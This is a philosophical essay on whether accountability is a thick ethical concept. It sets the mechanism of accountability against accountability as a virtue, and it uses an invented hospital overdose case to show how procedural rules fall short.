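# Accountability as a Thick Ethical Concept: What It Asks of Each Layer of an Organisation and Whether AI Systems Can Take Part

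## What does it mean to hold someone to account?

Being accountable means owing someone an explanation of one's conduct, having to answer their questions, and facing the consequences. People speak of accountability most often where one party exercises power or works on another's behalf, as ministers, company directors and nurses do. Political scientists, lawyers, psychologists, management scholars and moral philosophers have all written about it, but they have mostly not agreed on a definition.

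An invented case can illustrate the terms. Near the end of a double shift, a hospital nurse gives a patient ten milligrams of a drug when the chart says one. The patient spends two days in intensive care and recovers. The ward manager asks the nurse for an explanation. The nurse says he took the wrong box from a shelf where two strengths of the drug stood side by side in almost identical packaging. He also says he went ahead without the second check that the ward's rules require because no colleague was free to do it. A week later, the ward manager appears before the board, which has final authority over the hospital. Its members ask why she left one nurse on a double shift with nobody to check his work.

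In the meeting on the ward, the nurse is the actor (the person, organisation or system whose conduct is in question) and the ward manager is the forum (whoever may ask for an explanation, question it and judge it). The account is the nurse's explanation and justification of his conduct. When the ward manager answers to the board, she is the actor and the board is the forum.

### Bovens's definition and the three phases

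Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), repeating his 2007 definition. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum. The forum "can pose questions and pass judgement", after which the actor "may face consequences". A court, a journalist, a professional association or a parliament can be the forum, as can the actor's boss.

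In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, Bovens (2006) had already split the same sentence into seven conditions, which he uses to show what does not count as accountability. A satisfaction survey does not count because it creates no forum to which anyone owes an explanation. A citizens' panel, like the People's Panel that the Blair government set up in Britain, does not count either if officials only try out services on its members and owe them no justification. By the same test, a hospital does not become accountable to patients just by handing out feedback forms.

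Account-giving usually runs through three phases. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey by two computer scientists, calls them information, debate, and judgement or sanctions, using terms from the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. In the information phase, the actor reports what he did and, after a failure, why, so the nurse describes the shelf and the missing colleague. In the debate phase, the forum may test whether the report is complete and whether the conduct was defensible, so the ward manager can ask if the dose could have waited twenty minutes for a second person to check it. In the judgement phase, the manager reaches a conclusion, which may be favourable.

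Holding someone to account can lead to consequences, and punishment is only one kind. Cranefield and Oren borrow a list of four remedies from work on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation, and making sure the failure does not happen again. In the hospital, preventing a repeat might mean moving one of the boxes to another shelf.

The body that judges may also differ from the body that acts on the judgement. Bovens gives the example of an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. In many countries an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and recommend a remedy but cannot enforce it. Enforcement is left to parliament, which can press a minister, who can press the head of the agency.

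### Must there be a penalty?

Writers have long disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, is what distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He nevertheless writes "consequences", because "sanction" suggests formal penalties, which would exclude the ombudsman, and because forums often approve of what they find. For him, an informal consequence is enough, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

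In *Mapping accountability*, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg (2013) accuses Bovens and his Utrecht colleagues of reinventing the wheel and of wrongly taking "sanction" to mean only punishment, though his own list of conditions also treats the right to sanction as a right to punish. More usefully, he separates punishing an actor for failing to explain their conduct from punishing the conduct itself. Only the power to punish a failure to explain is essential, he argues, because without it decision-makers disclose only as much as they like and in effect hold themselves to account. Power to punish the conduct gives the forum extra leverage, but accountability can exist without it. He too cites ombudsmen, who typically cannot penalise officials for a bad decision but can go to court when officials withhold information.

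The distinction matters in hospitals. In *Accountability Keywords*, a review of the field's vocabulary, Fox (2022) notes that some efforts to reduce medical errors encourage staff to admit honest mistakes without punishment, so that others can learn from them. If accountability requires punishing wrongdoing, a hospital that does this has given up on it. On Lindberg's view, the hospital still holds its staff to account as long as it can discipline a nurse who refuses to say what happened.

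Fox also raises the case of an American criminal trial, where the accused may decline to testify and the court can convict and sentence someone who has explained nothing. Most people would say that the court has held the criminal to account, yet Bovens and Lindberg both make a duty to explain part of the definition. Ordinary usage therefore seems looser than either definition. In earlier work that Cranefield and Oren summarise, Fox treats accountability as a matter of degree. It is "soft" where an institution has to answer questions and "hard" where someone can also impose sanctions or compensation. That seems the most sensible approach, with Bovens's definition as the working one.

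### Responsibility, answerability, liability and transparency

Several neighbouring words overlap with accountability, and writers often swap one for another. The table gives each a fixed sense.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, looking forward | A duty to see to something | The nurse has a duty to give each of his patients the right dose. |
| Responsibility, looking back | Deserving credit or blame for an outcome | The nurse deserves some blame for the overdose, and whoever stacked the shelf may deserve some too. |
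| Answerability | Being open to a legitimate demand for reasons | The ward manager may ask the nurse why he skipped the second check, while a stranger in the corridor may not. |
| Liability | Having a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, whether or not one is to blame | The hospital may owe the patient damages even if its board did nothing wrong. |
| Transparency | The availability of information about conduct | The hospital publishes its yearly count of medication errors. |

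The word "responsibility" causes the most confusion. Cranefield and Oren cite two philosophers who each list nine senses of it, and the lists differ. They also repeat an example from Melvin Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty and the strangers eventually marry. The passenger may be responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call on the passenger to account for it. Someone can therefore be causally responsible for an outcome without being accountable for it.

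Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires responsibility. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes a prominent philosophical view that nobody can be accountable for something without also being responsible for it. He contrasts this with the view of Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability for computer systems and holds that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. Organisations make an assumption similar to Nissenbaum's. In the responsibility charts many businesses use, several people may be responsible for carrying out a task, but exactly one is accountable for it. For example, the ward manager answers to the board for an injection that someone else gave.

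Liability is a legal concept. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its principles on artificial intelligence, uses "liability" only for adverse legal consequences, and "accountability" for an ethical, moral or other expectation that guides conduct and allows people to give reasons for what they did.

Transparency by itself only gives a forum information. As Bovens points out, an agency's annual report leads to public debate only if a journalist, a campaign group or some "lonely Internet activist" notices it and gets a parliamentary committee to ask questions. He similarly separates accountability from control, because a superior can direct people through orders and budgets without ever asking them to explain themselves.

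Standing is the right of a particular person or body to demand an account. The ward manager has it because she delegated work to the nurse. The patient has it because the nurse harmed her, though she did not delegate work to him in the same sense. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, Lechterman calls the first case agent accountability, which is owed to whoever delegated a task, and the second forensic accountability, which concerns wrongdoing by general moral or legal standards. When people confuse the two, both sides of an argument about accountability can be right. For example, on one assessment that Lechterman reports, the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

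### From counting to justifying

The word "accountability" is Anglo-Norman in origin, and its early meaning was close to bookkeeping. Bovens follows Dubnick's history, which starts in 1085, when William I required England's property holders to "render a count" of what they possessed. Royal agents assessed these possessions and listed them in the Domesday Books. The landowners also had to swear loyalty to the crown. Dubnick reads the oath as the king acknowledging that they were independent agents who could accept a moral obligation to account for their actions. By the early twelfth century, the crown was auditing centrally and taking accounts twice a year.

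People had to justify their conduct in public long before English had the word "accountability". In ancient Athens, according to a history that Cranefield and Oren draw on, elected officials had to defend their conduct before the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who failed could face a jury, and then exile or death. The same history traces managerial accountability to the auditing of stewards who looked after other people's estates. An auditor could check a steward's figures against clear standards, whereas the Athenians might disagree about the standards themselves. The word "account" still reflects both practices, since it can mean a set of figures or a story that someone tells to justify what they did.

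William called his subjects to account. Over the centuries the direction reversed, and citizens now expect to hold those who govern them to account. Fox finds both directions still in use, as when managers audit their staff or protesters demand answers from the police.

Many languages have no exact equivalent of the word "accountability". Bovens names French, German, Spanish and Japanese among them. Fox warns against concluding that their speakers lack the idea, and quotes phrases from Mayan languages in Guatemala that express it in several words rather than a single noun. The Kaqchikel phrase means roughly that people must ask the authorities about the work they do for the community.

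Even in English, the word "accountability" has no settled use. Cranefield and Oren report a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptualisations. Lindberg, reading more widely, counted well over 100 subtypes and usages. Dubnick found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, but most of those bills hardly used it again and did not define it.

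### A virtue and a mechanism

Bovens's 2010 article divides these usages into two. Accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement in which an actor must explain, a forum may question and judge, and consequences may follow. All of the definitions above concern this mechanism. Accountability as a virtue is a quality of an actor who accepts being answerable and answers well. Bovens finds the virtue sense mostly, though not only, in American writing, and the mechanism sense in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European work.

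Accountability as a virtue can exist without accountability as a mechanism, and vice versa. A nurse who reports his own mistake before anyone has noticed it shows the virtue, even if his hospital has no procedure for reporting mistakes. Another hospital may have an incident panel, a complaints office and a yearly audit, but also a ward manager who answers every question truthfully without telling anyone anything useful. Researchers who study the virtue would fault her behaviour, while those who study the mechanism would look for a gap in the hospital's arrangements and might not find one.

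Lechterman adds that the two uses have nearly opposite connotations. When we call someone accountable for an overdose, we are usually preparing to blame them, but when we call someone an accountable nurse, we are praising them.

Of the two, the virtue is much harder to define. Bovens doubts that it can have a single standard, because what counts as accountable behaviour varies with the role, the institution, the period and the politics of whoever is judging. He cites a dispute that began in the 1930s between two scholars of government, Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich. Finer thought that a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day, while Friedrich thought that it was responsiveness to public needs. They could therefore reach opposite judgments of the same act.

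### Thick and thin concepts

Bovens calls the virtue a normative concept and uses the mechanism in a descriptive sense. Moral philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) includes kind, courageous, tactful and cruel among its examples. If we call the ward manager's treatment of the nurse cruel, we condemn it and also partly describe what she did to him. A thin concept, such as good or wrong, evaluates with little description, so calling her treatment of him wrong condemns it but leaves open whether she humiliated him, lied about him or broke a promise.

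Whether accountability is thick in this sense matters to anyone who has to write procedural rules for it. A procedural rule is one that an inspector can check was followed without judging whether the conduct was good. A requirement that a nurse file a report within 24 hours meets this definition, but a requirement that the nurse give an honest and adequate explanation does not. How much of accountability can procedural rules capture?

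It also matters to people at every layer of an organisation, meaning each level with its own powers and duties. In the hospital, these are front-line staff such as the nurse, middle managers such as the ward manager, the executives who run the hospital from day to day, and the board. Regulators and courts watch from outside. What does each of them owe? What would they all have to understand in the same way? Who should answer for an overdose when a tired nurse, a badly stacked shelf and too few staff on the rota all contributed to it?

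A further question is who or what can be an actor. Lechterman observes that some writers treat accountability as a quality of the people who design and deploy AI systems, and others as a quality of the systems themselves. Cranefield and Oren want to build software that can give accounts and demand them. If software had chosen the nurse's dose, could it be a party to accountability, or would it only be something else that people at the hospital have to answer for?

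## Is accountability a thick ethical concept?

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). As Väyrynen explains, Williams thought that thick concepts are both "guided by the world", because whether one applies depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because when one applies, it often gives someone a reason to act. If the ward manager treated the nurse cruelly, then the manager did particular things on the ward and has a reason to stop doing them.

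Williams and his critics mostly discussed words such as courageous, rude and lewd. Applying their arguments to accountability goes beyond what they wrote and gives different results for accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism.

### Williams's two features

As the name of a virtue, "accountable" has both of Williams's features. Suppose a colleague praises the nurse as an accountable person. Whether she is right depends on the facts, and she would be wrong if he had hidden the empty box. Her remark also gives the ward manager a reason to trust him. The same is true of "unaccountable". If staff call the ward manager unaccountable for dodging every question, the facts could prove them wrong, and if they are right, the board has a reason to step in.

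Accountability as a mechanism is a harder case. Anyone can find out whether the ward manager is accountable to the board by reading the hospital's rules and watching a meeting, so the facts clearly guide this use of the word. It is less obvious that this use guides action. Being accountable to the board may give her a reason to keep good notes, but that isn't enough to make the concept thick, since rain also gives her a reason to take an umbrella and "rain" is not a thick concept.

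The philosopher Jonathan Dancy suggests telling such cases apart by asking whether we need a further explanation of why something matters. Water matters to what someone should do only because of something else, such as thirst, whereas courage needs no further explanation. By this test, being accountable to the board is more like water, since it matters to the ward manager because she wants to keep her job or because she thinks the board is entitled to answers.

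But neither feature gives a strict test. Many philosophers think that facts about value are part of the world too, in which case even "good" is guided by the world. Williams himself held that people have reasons to act only when the action connects with their own motivations, so on his view the fact that an act is courageous does not automatically give anyone a reason to do it. Samuel Scheffler objected that words such as "fair", "impartial" and "consent" are hard to classify as thick or thin, and suggested that thickness comes in degrees. "Accountable", used as praise, probably belongs with these words, since it is more descriptive than "good" but less descriptive than "cruel".

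### Could an outsider predict who is accountable?

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell published an influential argument against non-cognitivists, who think that evaluative words mainly express attitudes such as approval, rather than beliefs that could be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that most of them split the meaning of a thick word into a description and an attitude. "Chaste", for example, might combine a description of sexual restraint with approval of it. McDowell took non-cognitivists to hold that the description alone settles what the word applies to.

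His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an evaluative concept splits into an evaluation and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases, then someone could learn which cases it covers without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn which cases it covers without understanding the evaluation.
3. Therefore, the concept does not split in this way.

McDowell supports the claim that nobody could learn this by asking us to imagine an outsider to a close-knit moral community who can make no sense of its sexual morality. The outsider would struggle to predict what members would call lewd next. Williams agreed. He thought an anthropologist could learn to use such a word without sharing the community's values, but only by imagining the point of those values.

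An observer might record everything that people in the hospital say and do, but be unable to see why anyone would owe anyone else an explanation. She could still describe the mechanism quite well. She could learn from the rules who reports to whom, and from the minutes which meetings ended in a dismissal.

She would find the virtue harder to recognise. After a few months, she might notice that people use the word "accountable" for colleagues who own up early, disclose a lot and accept criticism. Then a nurse who wants the ward manager to like him confesses to a mistake he did not make. Another refuses to discuss a patient's overdose with a journalist. A third says nothing for two days while checking the records, then gives a short, accurate answer. Going by her pattern, the observer would call the false confession accountable, and the refusal and the delay unaccountable. The staff would probably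 disagree with her each time. To do better, she would have to ask whether the journalist was entitled to an answer and whether two days was a reasonable time to take, but she cannot see the point of those questions.

This supports McDowell's premise, but someone could reply that the observer needs more cases, because all accountable conduct may share a neutral feature that nobody has discovered yet. People used the word "water" competently long before they knew that water was H2O. The shapelessness thesis, which the philosopher Simon Blackburn named, rules out such a feature. It holds that no neutral similarity unites everything an evaluative concept covers, whether or not the similarity is part of the concept's meaning. Margaret Little gives the example of cruelty. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, and she thinks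 nobody can say what these have in common without using the idea of cruelty.

Accountable conduct looks similarly varied. It can include reporting a wrong dose, publishing the hospital's accounts, resigning, or sitting through an angry meeting with a patient's family, though each of these can also be a way of avoiding questions.

### Is shapelessness special to ethics?

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness tells us much about ethics. He found no direct argument for the shapelessness thesis in the literature. The strongest conclusion he saw anyone explicitly defend was that the thesis might be true for all we know.

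He also offers a more general explanation of why outsiders fail, which is that a word can be hard to define in other terms even if it does not evaluate anything. Nobody seems able to say which experiences are painful without relying on an understanding of "painful", for example, and philosophers have had notorious difficulty defining even "horse" and "red". The observer in the hospital would fail if every description that avoided the idea of accountability left out some of the right cases or included wrong ones, and that could be true whether or not "accountable" evaluates anyone. Her failure is therefore weak evidence that accountability is thick, although it still matters to anyone who wants to replace the word with a checklist.

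Väyrynen also thinks that many evaluative words depend on context, as "old" does. People understand "old" even though an old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, because they know which standard applies to each. People disagree about which qualities make a good philosopher, but once a hiring committee has agreed on the qualities it wants and how much each one counts, an outsider has a decent chance of predicting its choices.

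One attempt to measure accountability fits this description. Bovens reports that a charity called One World Trust rated 30 large international organisations a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and complaint handling. To judge transparency, its raters asked, among other things, whether an organisation answered requests for information within a set time, justified its refusals and allowed appeals. The observer could check most of this, but the charity first had to decide that those four things mattered. The observer would also need to know what makes a justification adequate, if a feeble one does not count. Fixing the context makes accountability more predictable, but the standard still contains some value judgments.

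### Taking the concept apart

Separabilists think that a thick concept has distinct evaluative and descriptive parts. R. M. Hare, who distinguished thick from thin words in 1952 without using those names, thought that speakers could detach the evaluation from the description. Philippa Foot challenged this view in 1958, using the word "rude" as her example. She argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and so must condemn it.

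Hare replied that the same reasoning would prove too much. Väyrynen restates Hare's reply using "lewd". If the description alone could force us to condemn an act, anyone who agreed that a dance was an overt sexual display would have to disapprove of it, and many people do not. They can put "lewd" in scare quotes or choose a neutral word. Similarly, if a nurse worn out by audits says that her hospital is very "accountable" these days, her colleagues will understand what she is describing without hearing any praise. Foot's answer was that someone who dislikes the word "prune" and says "dried plum" instead is still talking about prunes. By the same reasoning, the nurse's distaste for the word does not make it false that her hospital is accountable.

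Hare also suggested asking whether a word's description or its evaluation is more firmly attached to it. If a hospital's staff began to use "accountable" as an insult for colleagues who inform on others, a newcomer would soon understand what they meant, but if they began to use it for colleagues who shred records, she would think they had misunderstood the word. By Hare's test, "accountable" is therefore thick, because he thought that a thick word's description was more firmly attached than its evaluation.

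Blackburn argues that to criticise a concept, we need to separate its description from its evaluation. To object properly to men who call adult women cute, he thinks, we have to distinguish the women's childlike, unthreatening appearance from the men's admiration of it. Someone who believes that constant questioning makes nurses timid would want to do the same with accountability. She could agree that the nurses answer for everything they do, but deny that this is admirable. Inseparabilists, who think that the description and the evaluation are fused, can still allow her criticism. They can agree that accountable conduct always involves answering to others, and she can then deny that any conduct involving this deserves admiration.

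Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) gave separabilists a better reply to McDowell. In their analysis, to call an act courageous is to say that it is good, that it involves accepting harm or risk for goods that outweigh the harm, and that this feature makes any such act good. The analysis contains a global evaluation, "good", which covers the whole concept, and an embedded evaluation, "goods", which is part of the description. An outsider who does not know which goals are good cannot work out which acts are courageous, even though the concept can be analysed into simpler parts.

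An analysis of "accountable" on the same pattern might read:

> Conduct is accountable if and only if it is good and in it an actor does two things: he explains and justifies what he did to someone with a legitimate claim to an explanation, as truthfully and fully as that claim warrants, and he accepts fair consequences. Any conduct in which an actor does both is good because he does them.

"Good" is the global evaluation here, while "legitimate", "warrants" and "fair" introduce embedded ones. The analysis explains the hospital cases. The journalist has no legitimate claim to a patient's private details, so someone can refuse to give them and still be accountable. The false confession does not count as accountability because it is not truthful. The observer could recognise explanations and consequences but could not tell which claims were legitimate or which consequences were fair.

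The analysis would be circular if the only way to explain a legitimate claim to an explanation were to say that someone may hold the actor accountable, and the inseparabilists would then have a point. That seems avoidable, because a person can understand why delegating a task to someone, or being injured by him, entitles her to ask him questions, without first having the idea of an accountable person. The analysis also works better if "good" means good in one respect, since a doctor might give grieving parents a full explanation but choose a cruel moment to do it.

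Elstein and Hurka also describe a simpler pattern, which they apply to just distributions. On that pattern, accountable conduct is good because it has certain features that answering to others can have, but the meaning of "accountable" doesn't specify which ones. Two people could then mean the same thing by the word while disagreeing about almost every case.

### Is the praise part of the meaning?

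All the views so far, except perhaps Blackburn's, place the evaluation in the meaning of the word. One way to test them is to use the word and then deny the evaluation. In Väyrynen's example, someone says that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but not bad in any way for being cruel, which sounds contradictory.

"Accountable" seems to express praise in only some uses. "She is a truly accountable person, and no better for it in any way" sounds odd, but "She is accountable to the board, and no better for it in any way" sounds fine. Similarly, "unaccountable" is only sometimes a criticism, since someone can naturally say that judges are unaccountable to voters and that this is a good thing. These are only intuitions about sentences, but they suggest that the praise attaches to accountability as a virtue rather than as a mechanism.

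Väyrynen thinks that even virtue words convey evaluations only through the way people use them. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality will avoid calling Isolde chaste, denying that she is chaste, or asking whether she is. If approval were simply part of what "chaste" asserts, we would expect it to disappear in denials and questions. Speakers can also set the approval aside by saying that Isolde can truthfully be called chaste, whether or not that is a good thing. They can likewise say that a nurse is accountable, whether or not that is a good thing.

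He concludes that the evaluation is usually "not at issue". When a colleague calls the nurse accountable, her main point is that his conduct fits the word. She takes for granted that such conduct tends to be good, and her listeners understand this because they know that people who use the word mostly approve of what it describes. One reply in defence of evaluative meaning comes from Brent Kyle, who points out that someone who thinks nothing could be chaste, because sexual restraint is not good, would also avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste, since asking implies that she might be.

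Blackburn has sometimes suggested that thick words convey evaluations the way "I have to work" can convey that the speaker will miss a party. The speaker can easily cancel that implication by adding that she is coming anyway. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter (2020) found experimental evidence that people cannot separate the evaluation from a thick word in this way. This counts against Blackburn's suggestion, but it does not decide between Väyrynen's view and the view that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning.

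Willemsen and Reuter also found some evidence that speakers can cancel the evaluation more easily with positive thick words than with negative ones. They suggest that different social norms govern praise and criticism. If "accountable" follows this pattern, calling the ward manager unaccountable condemns her more firmly than calling her accountable praises her.

### Evans's case for a virtue

Virtues such as courage and generosity are standard examples of thick concepts, so it would help to know whether being accountable is a virtue. In *Living accountably*, C. Stephen Evans (2023), a philosopher at Baylor University, argues that it is. He observes that in contemporary culture, holding people accountable usually means punishing them for something they have done. He wants to draw attention to people who willingly embrace being accountable before anything has gone wrong.

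For Evans, one person is accountable to another when the other has standing to expect certain things of her, to ask how well she has done them, and to judge her performance. Someone with the virtue of accountability plays this role well. She notices what others may rightly expect, tries conscientiously to meet those expectations, and welcomes the fact that she may have to explain herself. The virtue does not make her good at her job. Evans imagines a poor writer who has to produce speeches for a politician. If he is accountable, he will deliver them on time and learn from criticism, but he may never write a good one.

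The motive matters because people with bad motives can behave in much the same way. Evans contrasts the virtue with self-deception, arrogance and servility. In the hospital, an arrogant surgeon might refuse to answer to anyone less qualified than herself. A servile nurse might apologise to whoever shouts at him, and a self-deceived nurse might give the panel a false account that he sincerely believes.

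Peteet, Witvliet and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability as a virtue in medicine*, describe the balance similarly. They think an accountable doctor needs the practical wisdom to avoid both conforming by reflex to what others ask and disregarding it. They contrast a doctor who values a supervisor's feedback and perspective, and believes she can learn from them, with one who sees the feedback as a burden, thinks she already knows how to work, and would rather not change.

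Peteet and colleagues describe a patient who developed severe back pain five days after spinal surgery, while the original surgeon was on leave. The overloaded surgeon covering for him glanced at the scan, said it was probably fine and discharged the patient, who still could not walk. Doctors at another hospital reviewed the scan carefully and found a compressed nerve. Peteet and colleagues think the covering surgeon would have shown the virtue of accountability by examining the evidence properly and by trying to change the working conditions that put him under such stress. In their view, then, someone can fail to be accountable before anyone has asked for an explanation.

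An obvious objection is that Evans has merely renamed another virtue. Laney (2022), in *Accountability and the Cultivation of Virtue in Treatment*, notes that Evans and two colleagues class accountability under justice because it involves giving others their due. This seems reasonable. Gratitude arguably belongs under justice too, and people still find it useful to name it separately. Witvliet, Jang and colleagues developed a scale to measure accountability as a trait. Scores on it predicted flourishing and relationship repair better than conscientiousness or agreeableness did. This suggests that the trait is more than ordinary diligence or niceness, although a questionnaire cannot show that it is admirable.

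If Evans is right, the concept he describes is plausibly thick, but this does not show that the English word "accountable" usually expresses it. Evans and Rickabaugh (2022) admit in *Living Accountably* that the virtue has no generally recognised name, and Evans has considered calling it "responsibleness" or "answerability". The political usage that Bovens collected is better evidence about the word, because it shows that people already call officials accountable to praise them.

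### Two senses, a dual character or an endless dispute?

If the virtue and the mechanism are separate concepts, as Bovens holds, the mixed evidence is easy to explain. Researchers who study the virtue want to know why some officials behave accountably, while those who study the mechanism want to know how it may affect what officials do.

A rival explanation is that accountability is a single "dual character" concept, with a descriptive side and an evaluative side, either of which someone can satisfy alone. The usual example is "artist". Someone who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but people may deny that she is a true artist if her work lacks what they think art should have. Accountability fits this pattern well. A ward manager who attends every board meeting but never tells the board anything useful is accountable in one sense, and people might naturally add that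 she is not truly accountable. We don't use "truly" this way for a word with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank", so nobody would say that a river bank is not truly a bank because it does not lend money.

That comparison shows that the two uses of "accountable" have more in common than the two uses of "bank". Bovens connects them by explaining that mechanisms exist partly to keep officials behaving as the virtue requires. But a word can have several related senses without expressing a single concept, and Väyrynen notes that this could explain the "artist" cases too. He adds that the answer may depend on what philosophers mean by a concept. Two related senses seem the simpler explanation for "accountable", because the grammar often shows which one a speaker intends. "Accountable to the board" describes an arrangement, while "an accountable person" usually praises someone. The dual character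 explanation would change little, since only one side of the concept would express praise.

Bovens also calls the virtue "essentially contested", a phrase he takes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, because its standards vary and people do not agree on them. This conflates variation with disagreement. In most European parliamentary systems, as he says, people expect politicians to respond to parliament and the media, but expect civil servants to be loyal to their ministers and stay out of public view. People can agree on both standards, just as they can agree that a redwood and a bumblebee count as old at different ages. Finer and Friedrich did disagree, because they set different standards for the same civil servants.

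Väyrynen speculates that much of what philosophers call essential contestability comes down to reasonable disagreement about which standard a context calls for. People can disagree in this way even about who counts as tall. This may describe the form of Finer and Friedrich's dispute, but it understates the stakes, since they disagreed about whom a civil servant should serve. A concept can be both contestable and thick. If the virtue of accountability has evaluations embedded in it, people who disagree about which demands are legitimate will disagree about who is accountable.

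### What depends on the answer

The virtue of accountability is plausibly thick, but the mechanism is not thick in the usual sense, because someone can describe it without approving of it. The mechanism may still have a normative element, since Bovens requires that the actor "is, or feels, obliged" to inform the forum. A gang leader who questions his men about missing money, and punishes those whose answers he dislikes, makes them feel obliged. If feeling obliged is enough, the gang has an accountability mechanism. Evans would say it does not, because nobody is properly accountable to a bully.

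Political scientists who want to study bad regimes as well as good ones have a reason to count the gang example as accountability. If they side with Evans instead, they must judge whether a forum's demands are legitimate before they can say that a mechanism exists, though they still need not judge whether the mechanism is good. In Elstein and Hurka's terms, the concept would then have an embedded evaluation but no global one.

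For people who write rules, the important question is whether a neutral checklist could pick out exactly the conduct that shows the virtue.

| View | Is the evaluation part of the meaning? | Could a neutral checklist match the virtue? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | Yes, but speakers can detach it | Yes, in principle |
| Elstein and Hurka | Yes, as separate parts | Only after someone has judged which demands are legitimate and which consequences are fair |
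| Inseparabilists | Yes, fused with the description | Usually they say no |
| Väyrynen | No, speakers take it for granted | Perhaps, once a context has fixed the standard |

If separabilists like Elstein and Hurka are right, nobody can write good rules for accountability just by observing how people behave. The people writing the rules have to make value judgments first, and can then record some of their conclusions as rules. Only Hare's version of separability casts doubt on this claim, and even he conceded that we rarely have neutral equivalents for thick words. The claim could also hold if Väyrynen is right about meaning, because "accountable" might be hard to translate into other terms for the same reason that "painful" is.

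Separability weakens the idea that people must share a whole moral outlook before they can apply the word in the same way. They may only need to agree about particular things, such as who is entitled to an explanation and how full it should be. A manager could teach those separately to a new member of staff. But if either Hare or Väyrynen is right, Foot's hope of deriving values from facts would fail. A complete and neutral record of what the nurse did after the overdose would not by itself commit anyone to praising him.

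## Why does a procedural rule fall short of accountability?

A hospital that wanted to turn accountability into a procedure could start from Bovens's definition and keep only what an inspector can check. The result might be:

> After an incident, the actor (1) reports on his or her conduct to a forum and (2) answers the forum's questions. The forum (3) records a judgement and (4) imposes a penalty if the judgement is unfavourable.

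An inspector could confirm all of this from the minutes of a meeting. The rule leaves out Bovens's duty to justify one's conduct, because judging whether a nurse has justified what he did requires weighing his reasons. Four invented cases show what else it leaves out.

### A scapegoat gets a full hearing

Suppose a newspaper finds out about the overdose. The hospital's executives want the story to go away, so before anyone has heard from the nurse, they agree to dismiss him. He then gets a full hearing. He hands in a report and answers questions for two hours. The panel records that he was careless, and the hospital dismisses him. Nobody asks who put the two boxes side by side or who left the ward short of staff.

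Public demands for accountability often sound like demands for punishment. Romzek (2015), in *Living Accountability*, compares American political rhetoric to the Red Queen's cry of "Off with their heads!" In one of her examples, the 2014 scandal over secret waiting lists at veterans' hospitals, a congressman said that heads must roll and told the secretary in charge, Eric Shinseki, to fire the hospital directors responsible.

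The rule fails at step 3, which requires a judgement but doesn't require it to be based on the account. The hospital could add that requirement, and also specify that people may be penalised only for their own faults and in proportion to them. An inspector could check some of this, for example by making sure that nobody on the panel had planned the ward's staffing and that the panel gave written reasons. But executives who had already picked a scapegoat could also supply written reasons. Assessing those reasons requires someone to judge how much of the fault was the nurse's.

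One could reply that the hospital did hold the nurse to account, but unfairly. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, quote Kaler, who describes a "purely coercive" kind of accountability, in which people are accountable to whoever can punish them for misconduct. Kaler thinks that this kind has, if anything, the better claim to the name. But coercion alone would not help the hospital if it adopted the rule to find out why a patient received ten times her dose and to protect the next patient.

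### A fluent account is false

The ward manager did not ring a staffing agency on the afternoon of the overdose, but she tells the board that she rang one twice and that it had nobody to send. Her timeline is clear, she has an answer to every question, and the board records that it is satisfied.

She passes steps 1 and 2 because they only require her to say something. The obvious repair is to require that what she says be true. This needs no moral judgement, since an inspector can check whether she rang from the ward's phone records, though not from the minutes alone.

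But she could also have misled the board without saying anything false, by saying truthfully that the agency often has nobody to send and letting the board assume that she had asked. The hospital would therefore need to require a complete account as well as a true one. No account of a twelve-hour shift can include everything, so "complete" has to mean including everything relevant. Novelli and colleagues admit that it is not always easy to tell which information is relevant, and suggest that the kind of oversight the report is meant to serve can settle the question. That works if the board knows what it is looking for. A board that has never thought about drug packaging will not ask about the shelf, and someone has to judge whether the ward manager should have mentioned it anyway.

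### The questioner has no standing

Suppose a wealthy donor pays for the nurse's post. She summons him, asks for a written explanation of the overdose, questions him about it, declares him careless and stops paying for the post. This completes all four steps, but most people would say that the nurse owed her no explanation. The rule requires a forum but sets no conditions on who may act as one.

Novelli and colleagues think that accountability requires the two sides to recognise each other's authority. Whoever delegates a task authorises someone else to carry it out, and that person accepts that he will have to answer for it. An inspector could ask the nurse whether he recognises the donor's authority, but accountability depends on whether he ought to recognise it. A frightened nurse might say yes to anyone with money, and a defiant one might say no to his own manager.

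A list would work better. The hospital could write down that the ward manager, the board, the regulator, the patient and the patient's family may each ask for an explanation. An inspector could apply the list without judging anyone's claim to an explanation. The people who draw it up would still have to decide who belongs on it, and reconsider whenever someone they had not foreseen made a reasonable claim.

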